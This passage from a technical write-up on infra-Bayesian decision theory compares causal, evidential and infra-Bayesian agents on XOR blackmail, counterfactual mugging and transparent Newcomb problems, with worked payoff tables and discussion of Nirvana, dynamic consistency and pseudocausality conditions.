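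| Owner who would refuse | No letter, owner loses nothing | Letter arrives, owner loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose ten out of 1,000 such owners have termites. If all 1,000 would pay, the 990 without termites each receive a letter and pay $1,000, and the group loses $10,990,000, including termite damage. If all would refuse, only the ten with termites receive letters, and the group loses $10,000,000. Refusing saves an average of $990 per owner.

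An evidential agent who has just opened the letter reasons differently. Given the letter, paying implies no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing implies termites and a loss of $1,000,000, so the agent pays. Among people who receive letters, payers are better off than refusers. But paying doesn't remove any termites, and being willing to pay is why 99% of payers receive a letter. Giving zero credence to mistaken predictions doesn't help the evidential agent, because its inference from paying to "no termites" relies on the blackmailer being right.

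A causal decision theorist refuses to pay, because paying can't affect whether the house has termites. Refusing is the policy with the better average result, whereas in Newcomb's problem the causal decision theorist chooses the policy with the worse average result.

For the infra-Bayesian agent, Gelb applies the same construction as before, with one environment for each hard-coded prediction. On the reward scale, losing nothing is worth 1, losing $1,000 is worth 0.999 and losing $1,000,000 is worth 0. There are two policies and two possible predictions, which gives four cases:

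- **The agent pays, and the blackmailer predicted payment.** With probability 0.99 there are no termites, and the agent receives the letter and pays. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter. The expected reward is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.98901.
- **The agent pays, but the blackmailer predicted refusal.** With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, for a reward of 1. With probability 0.01 there are termites and a letter, and the agent's payment contradicts the prediction. That 0.01 of probability disappears from the model and counts as reward 1, so the total is 1.
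- **The agent refuses, but the blackmailer predicted payment.** With probability 0.99 the agent receives a letter and contradicts the prediction by refusing, so 0.99 of probability disappears and counts as reward 1. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter, for a reward of 0. The total is 0.99.
- **The agent refuses, and the blackmailer predicted refusal.** With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter. With probability 0.01 there are termites, and the agent refuses to pay. The expected reward is 0.99.

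| | Predicted payment | Predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.98901 | 1 | 0.98901 |
| Refuse | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent refuses to pay because refusing has an advantage of 0.00099. On a scale of $1,000,000, that is $990, which equals the average saving among the 1,000 owners. Gelb shows that refusing ranks above paying for any number of rounds, so a learning agent with this model among its hypotheses can have low regret only if it converges to refusing.

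In Newcomb's problem, a wrong prediction always scored higher than a correct one. Here a refuser scores 0.99 either way, so Murphy has no reason to prefer the correct prediction. The tie arises because losing nothing already has the maximum reward, so replacing that outcome with a contradiction makes no difference. If the reward scale also had to include a larger gain, losing nothing might be worth only 0.9. A refuser would then score 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 under the correct prediction and still 0.99 under the wrong one. The tie does no harm, because the refuser's worst-case value equals its true expected reward on either scale.

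### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The agent knows the rules, sees the coin land heads, and has to decide whether to pay.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the $100. The coin has already landed, so paying would neither cause the agent to receive the $10,000 nor be evidence that it will. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. An evidential agent that learned of the game in advance would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay on heads. In XOR blackmail, it would spend up to $990 on a device that stopped it from paying. In both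 problems, the agent can predict that it will later make a choice it now wants to prevent.

To put the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, let losing $100 be worth 0 and gaining $10,000 be worth 1. Breaking even is then worth 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. The four cases are as follows:

| | Predicted payment | Predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 (contradiction) + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
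| Refuse on heads | 0.5 × 1 (contradiction) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy of paying because 0.5 is greater than 0.0099. In both rows, the worst case is the one where the prediction is correct.

For the policy of paying, though, the wrong prediction scores only 0.005 higher than the correct one. A contradiction can occur only if the coin lands heads, so its effect shrinks when heads is unlikely. If the coin lands heads 1% of the time, paying is really worth $9,899, or about 0.99 on the scale. But if the predictor has wrongly predicted refusal, the policy scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.02. Murphy picks this wrong prediction, so the agent values the game at only $100.

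The agent would still pay on heads, since refusing scores 0.0099. But it would accept $1,000 to skip the game, which is worth almost ten times as much. So with a maximum reward of 1, the agent can choose the right action in a single round and still value the round incorrectly. This problem doesn't arise if a contradiction is worth infinite reward, as in the 2020 posts, because even a 1% chance of a contradiction then has infinite value.

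### After the coin lands heads

So far, the agent has compared policies before the toss. An evidential agent that did the same would also favour paying. Whether the infra-Bayesian agent pays after seeing heads depends on how it updates its beliefs.

Those beliefs consist of affine measures, the pairs of a measure and a constant from the earlier coin example. If a pair (m, b) gives history x the weight m(x), and r(x) is the reward for that history, the pair's value is

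Σ m(x) r(x) + b.

It has this name because it is a linear function of the rewards plus a constant. A hypothesis is a set of these pairs, and a policy's value is the lowest value that any pair in the set gives it. An ordinary probability distribution is a pair whose weights sum to 1 and whose constant is 0.

When the agent observes an event, it changes every pair in the set according to the rule

(m, b) → (m restricted to the event, b + the reward expected off the event).

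This generalizes the earlier coin calculation. The agent keeps the event's histories at their original weights and adds the expected reward that the other histories contributed to the constant.

In counterfactual mugging, the event is heads. Before the toss, both constants are 0. If the predictor expected payment, the tails branch has probability 0.5 and reward 1, so its constant becomes 0.5. If the predictor expected refusal, the tails branch has reward 0.0099, so its constant becomes about 0.005. The heads branch keeps a weight of 0.5 in both cases. The table shows how the agent scores its two options after seeing heads, with and without the constants:

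| | Predicted payment | Predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.005 = 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Pay, constants discarded | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuse, constants discarded | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With the constants, the scores are the same as before the toss, and the agent pays. Without them, the agent refuses, because the worst case is 0 for paying and 0.005 for refusing.

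The constant of 0.5 represents the $10,000 the agent would have received on tails. It belongs to the environment in which the predictor expected payment. If the agent refuses to pay, it contradicts that prediction, so the worst case comes from the other environment, where the constant is only 0.005. If the agent pays, the worst case comes from the first environment. The agent loses $100 on the branch it is in, but its calculation still includes what the same policy would have earned on tails.

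Earlier, when the agent updated on its own policy, the part of a distribution in which it had a different policy counted as 1. When it updates on an observation, the part it removes counts as its actual expected reward. Appel's reason is that an agent that has chosen one policy no longer cares what would have happened under another. But an agent that wants to stick to its plan must still care what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails.

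The same rule makes the agent refuse to pay after it has opened the blackmailer's letter. If the blackmailer predicted payment, the letter has weight 0.99. Without a letter, the agent would have had termites and a reward of 0, so the constant is 0. If the blackmailer predicted refusal, the letter has weight 0.01 and the constant is 0.99, because the agent would most likely have had no letter and no termites. Paying scores 0.98901 in the first environment and 0.01 + 0.99 = 1 in the second. Refusing scores 0.99 in both, so the agent refuses.

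Without the constants, paying would score 0.98901 and 0.01, while refusing would score 0.99 and 0. Paying would have the better worst case, 0.01 rather than 0, so the agent would pay, as the evidential agent does. In both problems, discarding the constants leads the infra-Bayesian agent to the evidential agent's choice.

### Rescaling, and doubts about the mugger

A Bayesian normally rescales the remaining probabilities after an observation so that they sum to 1. Appel and Kosoy also rescale, but they apply the same shift and factor to every pair in the set. To find the shift and factor, they calculate the worst-case value twice, first as if every history after the observation earned 0 and then as if every such history earned 1. They subtract the lower value from every constant, then divide all the weights and constants by the difference between the two values.

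In counterfactual mugging, the two values are 0.005 and 0.505, so the difference is 0.5. After rescaling, the heads branch has weight 1 in both environments, and the constants are about 0.99 and 0. Paying now scores 0.99 and refusing still scores 0.0099. Rescaling changes the size of the scores but not their order, because the agent rescales every pair in the set the same way. If it rescaled each pair separately, it would lose the information about how strongly each one had predicted the observation.

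The factor of 0.5 happens to equal the probability of heads. In XOR blackmail, the corresponding factor for the letter is 0.99, although an agent that refuses receives the letter only 1% of the time. Appel and Kosoy call this factor a probability but warn against reading it as one. The factor measures how much the agent's worst-case reward could still depend on what happens after the observation.

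When an agent has several hypotheses, the factor replaces the usual likelihood. A Bayesian agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy proved that an infra-Bayesian agent can update each hypothesis separately and then multiply its weight by this factor instead. If nothing the agent does after the observation can affect its worst-case reward under a hypothesis, the factor is 0 and the agent can ignore that hypothesis from then on.

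This lets us check whether the agent would pay anyone who told it a story about a coin. Suppose it gives weight w to the mugger being a genuine predictor and 1 − w to the mugger being a fraud who tosses a fair coin, asks for $100 on heads and pays nothing on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the mugger is genuine and −$50 if not, while refusing is worth $0 either way. The agent favours paying if w is greater than 0.01.

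After heads, the factor is 0.5 under both hypotheses, so w stays the same. On the rescaled values, paying scores 0.99 if the mugger is genuine and 0 if the mugger is a fraud, and refusing scores 0.0099 in both cases. The agent still pays only if w exceeds 0.01. It will keep its $100 if a stranger's story is implausible, but with these stakes it will pay if the story has a 2% chance of being true.

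### The dynamic consistency theorem

These examples illustrate a general theorem about dynamic consistency, which Appel and Kosoy proved in 2020. An agent is dynamically consistent if it never disapproves in advance of a choice it will make after an observation. Suppose the agent's behaviour is fixed everywhere except after some history h, and it is comparing two ways of continuing after h. The theorem states that the agent, using its updated beliefs, ranks the two continuations in the same order, ties included, as it ranked the corresponding complete policies using its original beliefs.

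The theorem follows from an equation that links the two sets of values:

value of the complete policy = A + P × value of the continuation after h.

Here A is the complete policy's worst-case value if everything after h earned 0, and P is the factor used for rescaling. Neither depends on the continuation the agent chooses, so as long as P is greater than 0, a better continuation always means a better complete policy. In counterfactual mugging, A is 0.005 and P is 0.5. Paying is worth 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5, and refusing is worth 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.0099. Both match the values before the toss.

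The theorem assumes that the agent knows what it would have done if h had not happened. This is trivial in counterfactual mugging, because the agent has nothing to decide on tails. The assumption matters in the earlier coin example, where the first environment rewards naming the side that came up. The second gives a reward of 0.5 on tails whatever the agent says, and on heads it rewards only the answer "tails". An agent that would have said "tails" on tails should also say "tails" on heads.

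Now suppose the agent knows that it would have mistakenly said "heads" if the coin had landed tails. The tails branch then contributes 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" scores 0 in the first environment and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0. The agent should now say "heads", so the mistake it would have made on tails has changed the right answer on heads.

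An agent with a single probability distribution over ordinary environments does not have this problem. What it would have earned on tails adds the same amount to each of its options on heads, so it can ignore that amount. For an agent with a set of environments, the amount can differ between environments and so change which one is worst. Appel and Kosoy describe full knowledge of one's behaviour on other branches as a theoretical gold standard that real agents don't meet. They also note that, in analysing the standard decision problems, they assume the agent already has the right hypothesis and don't show how it would arrive at it.

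One commenter on the 2020 introduction questioned whether the agent should keep following its earlier ranking. The commenter changed the coin example so that in the second environment, saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. The worst case for naming the side that comes up rises to 0.3, but before the toss, always saying "tails" still has the best worst case, at 0.5. Once the coin has landed heads, however, the commenter thought the agent should say "heads", because that earns at least 0.1 in either environment, whereas saying "tails" might earn nothing.

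One of the framework's developers replied that the same challenge applies to Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent to derive its present beliefs from its earlier ones. The developer also argued that consistency is useful for learning, because regret is defined from the standpoint of the prior and an algorithm designed to keep regret low should therefore stick to that standpoint. The developer accepted that an agent may sometimes have good reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning, for example after more computation.

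The defence is convincing for repeated play, where an agent that always pays the mugger on heads earns $4,950 per round on average and one that always refuses earns nothing. In a single encounter, the theorem guarantees only that the earlier and later rankings agree. If someone thinks that only the branch they are in should matter, the theorem gives them no reason to follow the shared ranking.

### How much of the objection survives

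The three theories recommend the following:

| | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The objection is therefore wrong as stated. An evidential agent that rules out mistaken predictions gives a different answer from the infra-Bayesian agent in two of the three problems, and in both it does worse on average.

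The set of environments isn't equivalent to a probability distribution either. Suppose the agent gave each prediction a probability of one half, kept the reward of 1 for contradictions, and averaged the scores instead of taking the minimum. In XOR blackmail, paying would score about 0.995 and refusing 0.99, so the agent would pay. In counterfactual mugging, paying would score about 0.502 and refusing about 0.505, so it would refuse. Averaging makes the agent seek out contradictions, which leads to the wrong policy in both problems.

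The introduction's author also replied that the infra-Bayesian agent has no probability distribution over worlds because one would be too large to hold in memory. That argument has little force here, since each problem has only two relevant predictions. The agent uses ordinary probabilities for the termites and the coin, and needs the set only for the prediction.

A revised version of the objection is harder to answer, because an evidential agent that chose a complete policy before observing anything and kept to it would assign exactly the infra-Bayesian values. These are 0.98901 for paying and 0.99 for refusing in XOR blackmail, and 0.5 for paying and 0.0099 for refusing in counterfactual mugging. The author's explanation also supports this objection, since the author attributes the evidential agent's refusal in counterfactual mugging to its ignoring branches that the evidence has ruled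 out. In both problems, the agents disagree because they treat those branches differently, and a Bayesian who follows updateless decision theory treats them as the infra-Bayesian agent does.

Another reader of the introduction asked why one should not combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory instead. Appel and Kosoy proved that when a hypothesis consists of a single policy-dependent environment, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses exactly the policies that updateless decision theory recommends. XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging both fit this description, because their rules fix every probability once the agent's policy is known. The two problems show that the infra-Bayesian agent is not an ordinary evidential agent, but they are not a reason to prefer it to an updateless Bayesian.

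After heads, the infra-Bayesian agent can carry its plan forward and choose correctly using only the remaining weights and one constant for each prediction. It does not need to return to its original prior and compare every complete policy. An updateless Bayesian could reach the same decision by redoing that comparison, so whether the framework is necessary depends on problems in which the agent cannot reduce its uncertainty to a single policy-dependent environment.

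## Transparent boxes with a perfect predictor: the pseudocausality condition and its failure

In Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, the agent always has some chance of reaching a situation where its action refutes a false prediction by Omega. When both boxes are transparent, a false prediction can keep the agent from reaching the only situation where its action would refute that prediction. The infra-Bayesian agent then can't distinguish a policy that earns $1,000,000 from one that earns $1,000.

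### A box that is full only for one-boxers

The agent now sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses. One box holds $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the other if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. Omega is never wrong. The agent can respond in two ways to a full box and in two ways to an empty one, so it has four policies:

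| Policy | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Empty box | $0 |
| Always two-box | Empty box | $1,000 |

No policy earns $1,001,000, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it.

A causal decision theorist who sees a full box takes both boxes, since doing so adds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist does the same, because the agent can already see the million and its choice provides no further evidence about it. Both therefore find the box empty and leave with $1,000. The success of evidential agents in the original problem is a weak argument for their theory if it disappears when the boxes are transparent. As in the original problem, evidential decision theory can't evaluate an action that the agent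 is already certain it won't take. Updateless decision theory doesn't have this problem and recommends either of the policies that earn $1,000,000.

The infra-Bayesian construction needs four environments, one for each hard-coded prediction. The table uses the same scale as before, with $1,001,000 equal to 1. Every 1 in the table marks a case where the agent contradicts the hard-coded prediction.

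| Agent's policy | Predicted "always one-box" (full) | Predicted "one-box if full, two-box if empty" (full) | Predicted "two-box if full, one-box if empty" (empty) | Predicted "always two-box" (empty) | Worst case | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
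| Always two-box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

"Always two-box" and "one-box if full, two-box if empty" tie for the best worst case at 0.001, although the latter earns the million when Omega predicts it correctly. Its worst case is the environment in which Omega has predicted "always two-box". The box is empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000. Omega is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees a full box and so never contradicts the prediction. "Always one-box" has a lower worst case. If Omega has predicted "two-box if full, one-box if empty", the agent finds an empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing.

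Raising the reward for a contradiction doesn't help here, because the chance of exposing a false prediction is zero. In counterfactual mugging with a 1% chance of heads, that chance was small but not zero, so an infinite reward made up for it.

The worst-case values are still valid guarantees. An agent that follows "one-box if full, two-box if empty" is guaranteed at least $1,000 and actually receives $1,000,000. The guarantees cause harm when the agent uses them to choose between policies, because any minor consideration can break a tie. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to this model of Omega and 0.01 to the hypothesis that a fair coin decides whether the box is full. "One-box if full, two-box if empty" is then worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 500,500 = $5,995, and "always two-box" is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 501,000 = $6,000. The agent therefore always two-boxes because of a $5 difference,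 which costs it $999,000 if Omega is real.

Repeating the game doesn't break the tie because, as Gelb points out, an agent can have low regret on this model whichever way it responds to a full box. The model's benchmark is $1,000 per round, so an agent that finds an empty box every time and takes both boxes has no regret.

### Two definitions of pseudocausality

The pseudocausality condition rules out such cases. Appel and Kosoy defined it in 2020 as a property of belief functions, and Gelb later defined it as a property of decision problems.

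The 2020 definition compares the sets that a belief function Θ assigns to different policies. Suppose Θ allows a measure m under policy π, and another policy π′ could also have produced every history to which m gives weight. Then Θ must allow m under π′ as well:

if m ∈ Θ(π) and π′ could produce every history in the support of m, then m ∈ Θ(π′).

The support of m is the set of histories with positive weight. If both policies could produce every history in the support, they differ only in situations that have probability zero under m. Under the condition, what happens to the agent therefore can't depend on what it would do in situations that never arise.

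With transparent boxes, each policy leads to a single history. "Always two-box" leads to an empty box, both boxes taken and $1,000. "One-box if full, two-box if empty" is also consistent with that history, because it too two-boxes when the box is empty. The 2020 condition therefore requires the history to be in that policy's set, but Omega's rule allows the policy only the history with the full box, so the condition is violated. It is also violated by "two-box if full, one-box if empty", which leads to an empty box and $0, because "always one-box" is consistent with that history too.

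If we add the missing histories so that the condition holds, the worst case for "one-box if full, two-box if empty" falls to 0.001 and the worst case for "always one-box" falls to 0. These are the values in the table, so hard-coding the predictions has the same effect as adding the missing histories.

Gelb's definition also depends on rewards. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy leading only to outcomes compatible with π* is also optimal. An outcome is compatible with π* if π* would have taken the same actions after the same observations. Every suboptimal policy must therefore differ from π* in at least one situation that can arise under that suboptimal policy.

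The transparent problem has two optimal policies, "always one-box" and "one-box if full, two-box if empty", and neither has this property. The suboptimal policy "always two-box" leads to an outcome compatible with "one-box if full, two-box if empty", and the suboptimal policy "two-box if full, one-box if empty" leads to an outcome compatible with "always one-box". The problem therefore fails Gelb's condition as well.

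Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging satisfy both definitions:

- **Newcomb's problem.** The one-boxer's history includes taking one box and the two-boxer's includes taking both, so neither policy could have produced the other's history.
- **XOR blackmail.** An owner who refuses has a 1% chance of receiving the letter and refusing, which an owner who pays could not do. An owner who pays has a 99% chance of receiving the letter and paying, which an owner who refuses could not do.
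- **Counterfactual mugging.** The coin lands heads half the time, and the agent then either pays or refuses. Neither policy could produce the other's response.

Both definitions ask only whether the probability of a revealing situation is zero, so a 1% chance of receiving the letter is enough.

### A box that is empty only for two-boxers

The two definitions disagree about another version with transparent boxes. Omega now fills the box unless it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The contents no longer depend on what the agent would do on seeing the box full.

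The best policy is "two-box if full, one-box if empty". Omega foresees that the agent would take the empty box alone and get nothing, so it fills the box. The agent then takes both boxes and earns $1,001,000. The four predictions give the following rewards:

| Agent's policy | Predicted "always one-box" (full) | Predicted "two-box if full, one-box if empty" (full) | Predicted "one-box if full, two-box if empty" (empty) | Predicted "always two-box" (empty) | Worst case | True reward |
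|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 1 | 1 (paid) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Always two-box | 1 | 1 (paid) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the two entries marked "paid", the agent acts as predicted and actually receives $1,001,000. Every other 1 marks a contradiction. The worst case now equals the true reward for all four policies, so the agent chooses the best policy.

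The problem meets Gelb's condition because no inferior policy has an outcome compatible with the optimal policy. The only optimal policy is "two-box if full, one-box if empty". Under "always one-box", the agent takes a full box alone, and under the other two policies it takes both boxes when one is empty. The optimal policy would do neither.

The same problem makes the 2020 condition fail for two pairs of policies. "Always one-box" leads to a full box and $1,000,000. "One-box if full, two-box if empty" could also have produced that history, but its set contains only the history with an empty box and $1,000. Similarly, "two-box if full, one-box if empty" leads to a full box and $1,001,000. "Always two-box" could also have produced that history, but its set does not contain it.

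These violations are harmless because the missing histories are better than the ones already in the sets. For example, adding a history worth 0.999 to a set whose minimum is 0.001 leaves the minimum unchanged. In the earlier version, the missing histories were worse, so adding them lowered the value of good policies.

Whether a missing history is better or worse depends on the agent's rewards, which are not part of the 2020 definition. Suppose Omega follows the same rule, but the agent gets 1 if the box is empty and 0 if it is full. "Always two-box" and "one-box if full, two-box if empty" both guarantee an empty box, so both actually earn 1. But "always two-box" acts as predicted in the environment where Omega has predicted "two-box if full, one-box if empty" and filled the box, so its worst case is 0. "One-box if full, two-box if empty" acts as predicted in the environment where Omega has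 predicted "always one-box" and filled the box, so its worst case is also 0. The other two policies score 0 as well, so the agent has no basis for choosing among the four. With these rewards, the problem also fails Gelb's condition.

In problems like these, where the rules fix a single distribution for each policy, the 2020 condition is strictly stronger than Gelb's. Take any optimal policy and suppose that all the outcomes of another policy are compatible with it. Under the 2020 condition, the other policy's distribution is in the optimal policy's set. That set contains only one distribution, so the two policies have the same distribution and the same expected reward. The other policy is therefore optimal too, as Gelb's condition requires.

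Appel and Kosoy also gave an informal rule in 2020. A perfect predictor causes no trouble if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, but it does cause trouble if the agent has to make a good situation worse to make it possible. The empty-box version is harmless under this rule, because taking the empty box alone sacrifices $1,000 in a situation that the policy prevents. The full-box version causes trouble, because leaving $1,000 behind when the other box is full makes the full box possible. For the empty-box version, the rule therefore agrees with Gelb's definition and not with Appel and Kosoy's own formal one.

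### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

In the 2021 reformulation, Appel sorted belief functions into three classes by what the hidden state of the world must contain. The hidden state is whatever determines the agent's observations, whether or not the agent can see it.

| Class | Hidden state | How the agent's policy makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A deterministic environment, which gives the next observation after any history and action | The environment responds to each action |
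| Pseudocausal | A complete history of actions and observations | An action that departs from the history produces a contradiction |
| Acausal | A complete history tagged with the policy that produces it | The policy rules out every history with a different tag |

Every causal belief function is also pseudocausal, and the acausal class contains all belief functions. Calling a problem acausal usually means that it is not pseudocausal.

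A problem is called causal here if an ordinary environment can reproduce its payoffs. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box is causal in this sense, although a causal decision theorist would reject that environment as a description of how the boxes work. XOR blackmail is not causal, because the chance of receiving the letter depends on how the agent would respond to it, and an ordinary environment has to fix that chance before the agent acts. Counterfactual mugging isn't causal either, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

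An early newsletter summary of the reformulation described pseudocausal beliefs as excluding any influence of the agent's policy. Appel corrected this, pointing out that XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are both pseudocausal. The agent has influence in both problems because it can act in a way that makes a bad history inconsistent.

Complete histories are not enough for the transparent version in which the agent has to one-box on a full box. Omega's rule allows three of them:

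- The box is full, and the agent takes it alone for $1,000,000.
- The box is empty, and the agent takes it alone for $0.
- The box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000.

An agent with the policy "one-box if full, two-box if empty" can follow the history in which it takes the full box alone, for a reward of 0.999, or the one in which it finds the box empty and takes both, for 0.001. The policy contradicts the history in which the agent takes an empty box alone, so that history counts as a reward of 1. The worst case is 0.001, the same as with four hard-coded predictions. "Always two-box" contradicts both histories in which the agent takes one box and follows the one in which it takes both, so its worst case is also 0.001.

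If each history is tagged with the policy that leads to it, the history with the full box appears twice, once tagged "always one-box" and once tagged "one-box if full, two-box if empty". The other two histories each have one tag. An agent that evaluates "one-box if full, two-box if empty" updates on having that policy, and each history with another tag counts as 1. Only the full-box history tagged with that policy can then lower the worst case, so the policy is worth 0.999. By the same calculation, "always two-box" is worth 0.001. Without the tags, the history worth 0.001 was possible under both policies.

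Gelb's model does not handle this problem, even though each of its hidden states contains a policy. It checks that policy against the agent's actions one at a time, and only after observations that actually occur, so it never compares it with the agent's policy as a whole. Appel proved that this limitation is general. Any model that starts from a set of hidden states and moves from one to the next in response to actions yields a pseudocausal belief function, apart from a possible rescaling, if the transitions meet some technical conditions. This is true whatever the states contain. To get acausal beliefs, the modeller must also update the starting states on the agent's complete policy before the first step.

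### What the translations preserve

Appel and Kosoy proved that one can convert a pseudocausal belief function into a causal one without changing the value of any policy. The modeller adds a state called Nirvana, which has the maximum reward. The agent enters Nirvana whenever its action departs from the history, and it never leaves. For a pseudocausal problem, we can therefore describe the agent's beliefs equally well as a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana added or as a belief function without it. In the 2020 version, removing Nirvana also gives back the original belief function exactly.

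Going from acausal to pseudocausal is simple but can lose information. The modeller deletes the policy tags, which amounts to letting Omega make false predictions. Deleting the tags leaves the values unchanged if false predictions are sufficiently likely to come to light. Appel made this precise with a number x between 0 and 1. Suppose Omega has predicted one policy and the agent follows another. Then for every such pair, we need

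chance that the agent contradicts the prediction ≥ x × how much the prediction changes what happens.

The amount of change is the total variation distance between the distribution that Omega's prediction would lead to and the one that a correct prediction would lead to. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If there are several distributions for the correct prediction, the distance is measured to the nearest one. Appel proved that if the inequality holds and all ordinary rewards lie between 0 and x, deleting the tags does not change the value of any policy.

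In the problems covered so far, two policies that lead to different outcomes never have any outcome in common, so the distance is 1. The largest possible x is then the smallest chance of exposing a false prediction:

| Problem | 2020 condition | Gelb's condition | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Met | Met | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | Met | Met | 0.5 |
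| XOR blackmail | Met | Met | 0.01 |
| Transparent boxes, full only for one-boxers | Broken | Broken | None |
| Transparent boxes, empty only for two-boxers | Broken | Met | None |

The third column of results also explains why the agent undervalued counterfactual mugging when the coin had only a 1% chance of landing heads. In that game, x is 0.01. If we scale the ordinary rewards to fit between 0 and 0.01 and keep the reward for a contradiction at 1, paying scores 0.0099 when the predictor expects payment. When the predictor wrongly expects refusal, paying scores 0.01 × 1 plus about 0.0001, or about 0.0101. The correct prediction is again the worst case, so the agent values the game correctly.

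The agent can still choose well when the value is below 1. Meeting the inequality guarantees correct values for any rewards, but values can be correct for a particular set of rewards without it. In XOR blackmail, the agent chose correctly and valued both policies correctly with rewards that covered the whole range from 0 to 1. For the transparent problems, no positive x works because some false predictions have no chance of being exposed. In the version where the box is empty only for two-boxers, those false predictions happen to favour the agent.

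The drawback of shrinking the rewards is that contradictions become more valuable relative to everything else. This gives the agent a stronger incentive to take any action that every distribution in its set makes unlikely.

### The repairs proposed in 2020

Appel and Kosoy knew in 2020 that their construction failed with transparent boxes. They found the same tie in an example with $100 and $1. They proposed adding a small chance of error or exploration, and also offered two solutions that keep Omega a perfect predictor.

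One solution is to use acausal belief functions directly. The modeller writes down what Omega's rule implies for each policy instead of building environments with hard-coded predictions. The policy "one-box if full, two-box if empty" then leads only to the history with the full box, so its value is 0.999. The agent picks either this policy or "always one-box" and earns $1,000,000.

The theorem about agreement with updateless decision theory can cover transparent boxes because it concerns an agent that uses the acausal belief function for the policy-dependent environment. If the agent uses hard-coded predictions instead, the theorem applies only where the conversion preserves the values. The results on updating and dynamic consistency also hold for acausal belief functions.

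The one restriction on Omega is that changes to the agent's policy in the very distant future can have only a small effect on what happens now. In repeated play, Omega can fill the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds. It cannot make the first round depend on whether the agent will one-box forever, because then a single change arbitrarily far in the future could empty the box today. Without this restriction, the agent might have no best policy.

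The agent can no longer picture itself as living in one of several environments that respond to its actions. By Appel's theorem on hidden states, a step-by-step model can replace that picture only if it first takes the agent's complete policy as an input. The agent's beliefs then have to cover how it would respond to observations it will never make, and it can never check that part of its beliefs through experience.

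The other solution keeps the set of environments and changes the notion of probability. Appel and Kosoy define a surmeasure as an ordinary measure together with a label that marks each history ending in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A history with positive weight must be marked possible, but one with zero weight may be too. They write the probability of such a zero-weight history as 0<sup>+</sup>, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

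Suppose the agent's policy is "one-box if full, two-box if empty", Omega has predicted "always two-box", and Omega fills the box by mistake with probability ε. If ε is positive, the agent has some chance of seeing a full box, taking it alone and reaching Nirvana. With an infinite reward for Nirvana, the policy's value in this environment is then infinite, however small ε is. When ε is 0, the value drops to $1,000, which lets Murphy use the false prediction.

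With surmeasures, the limit is an environment in which the agent finds the box empty with probability 1 and reaches Nirvana with probability 0<sup>+</sup>. An infinite reward with probability 0<sup>+</sup> still counts as infinite, so Murphy avoids this environment. The worst case for the policy is now a correct prediction, which earns the agent $1,000,000. "Always two-box" is still worth $1,000, because an agent that always two-boxes never contradicts the prediction that it will.

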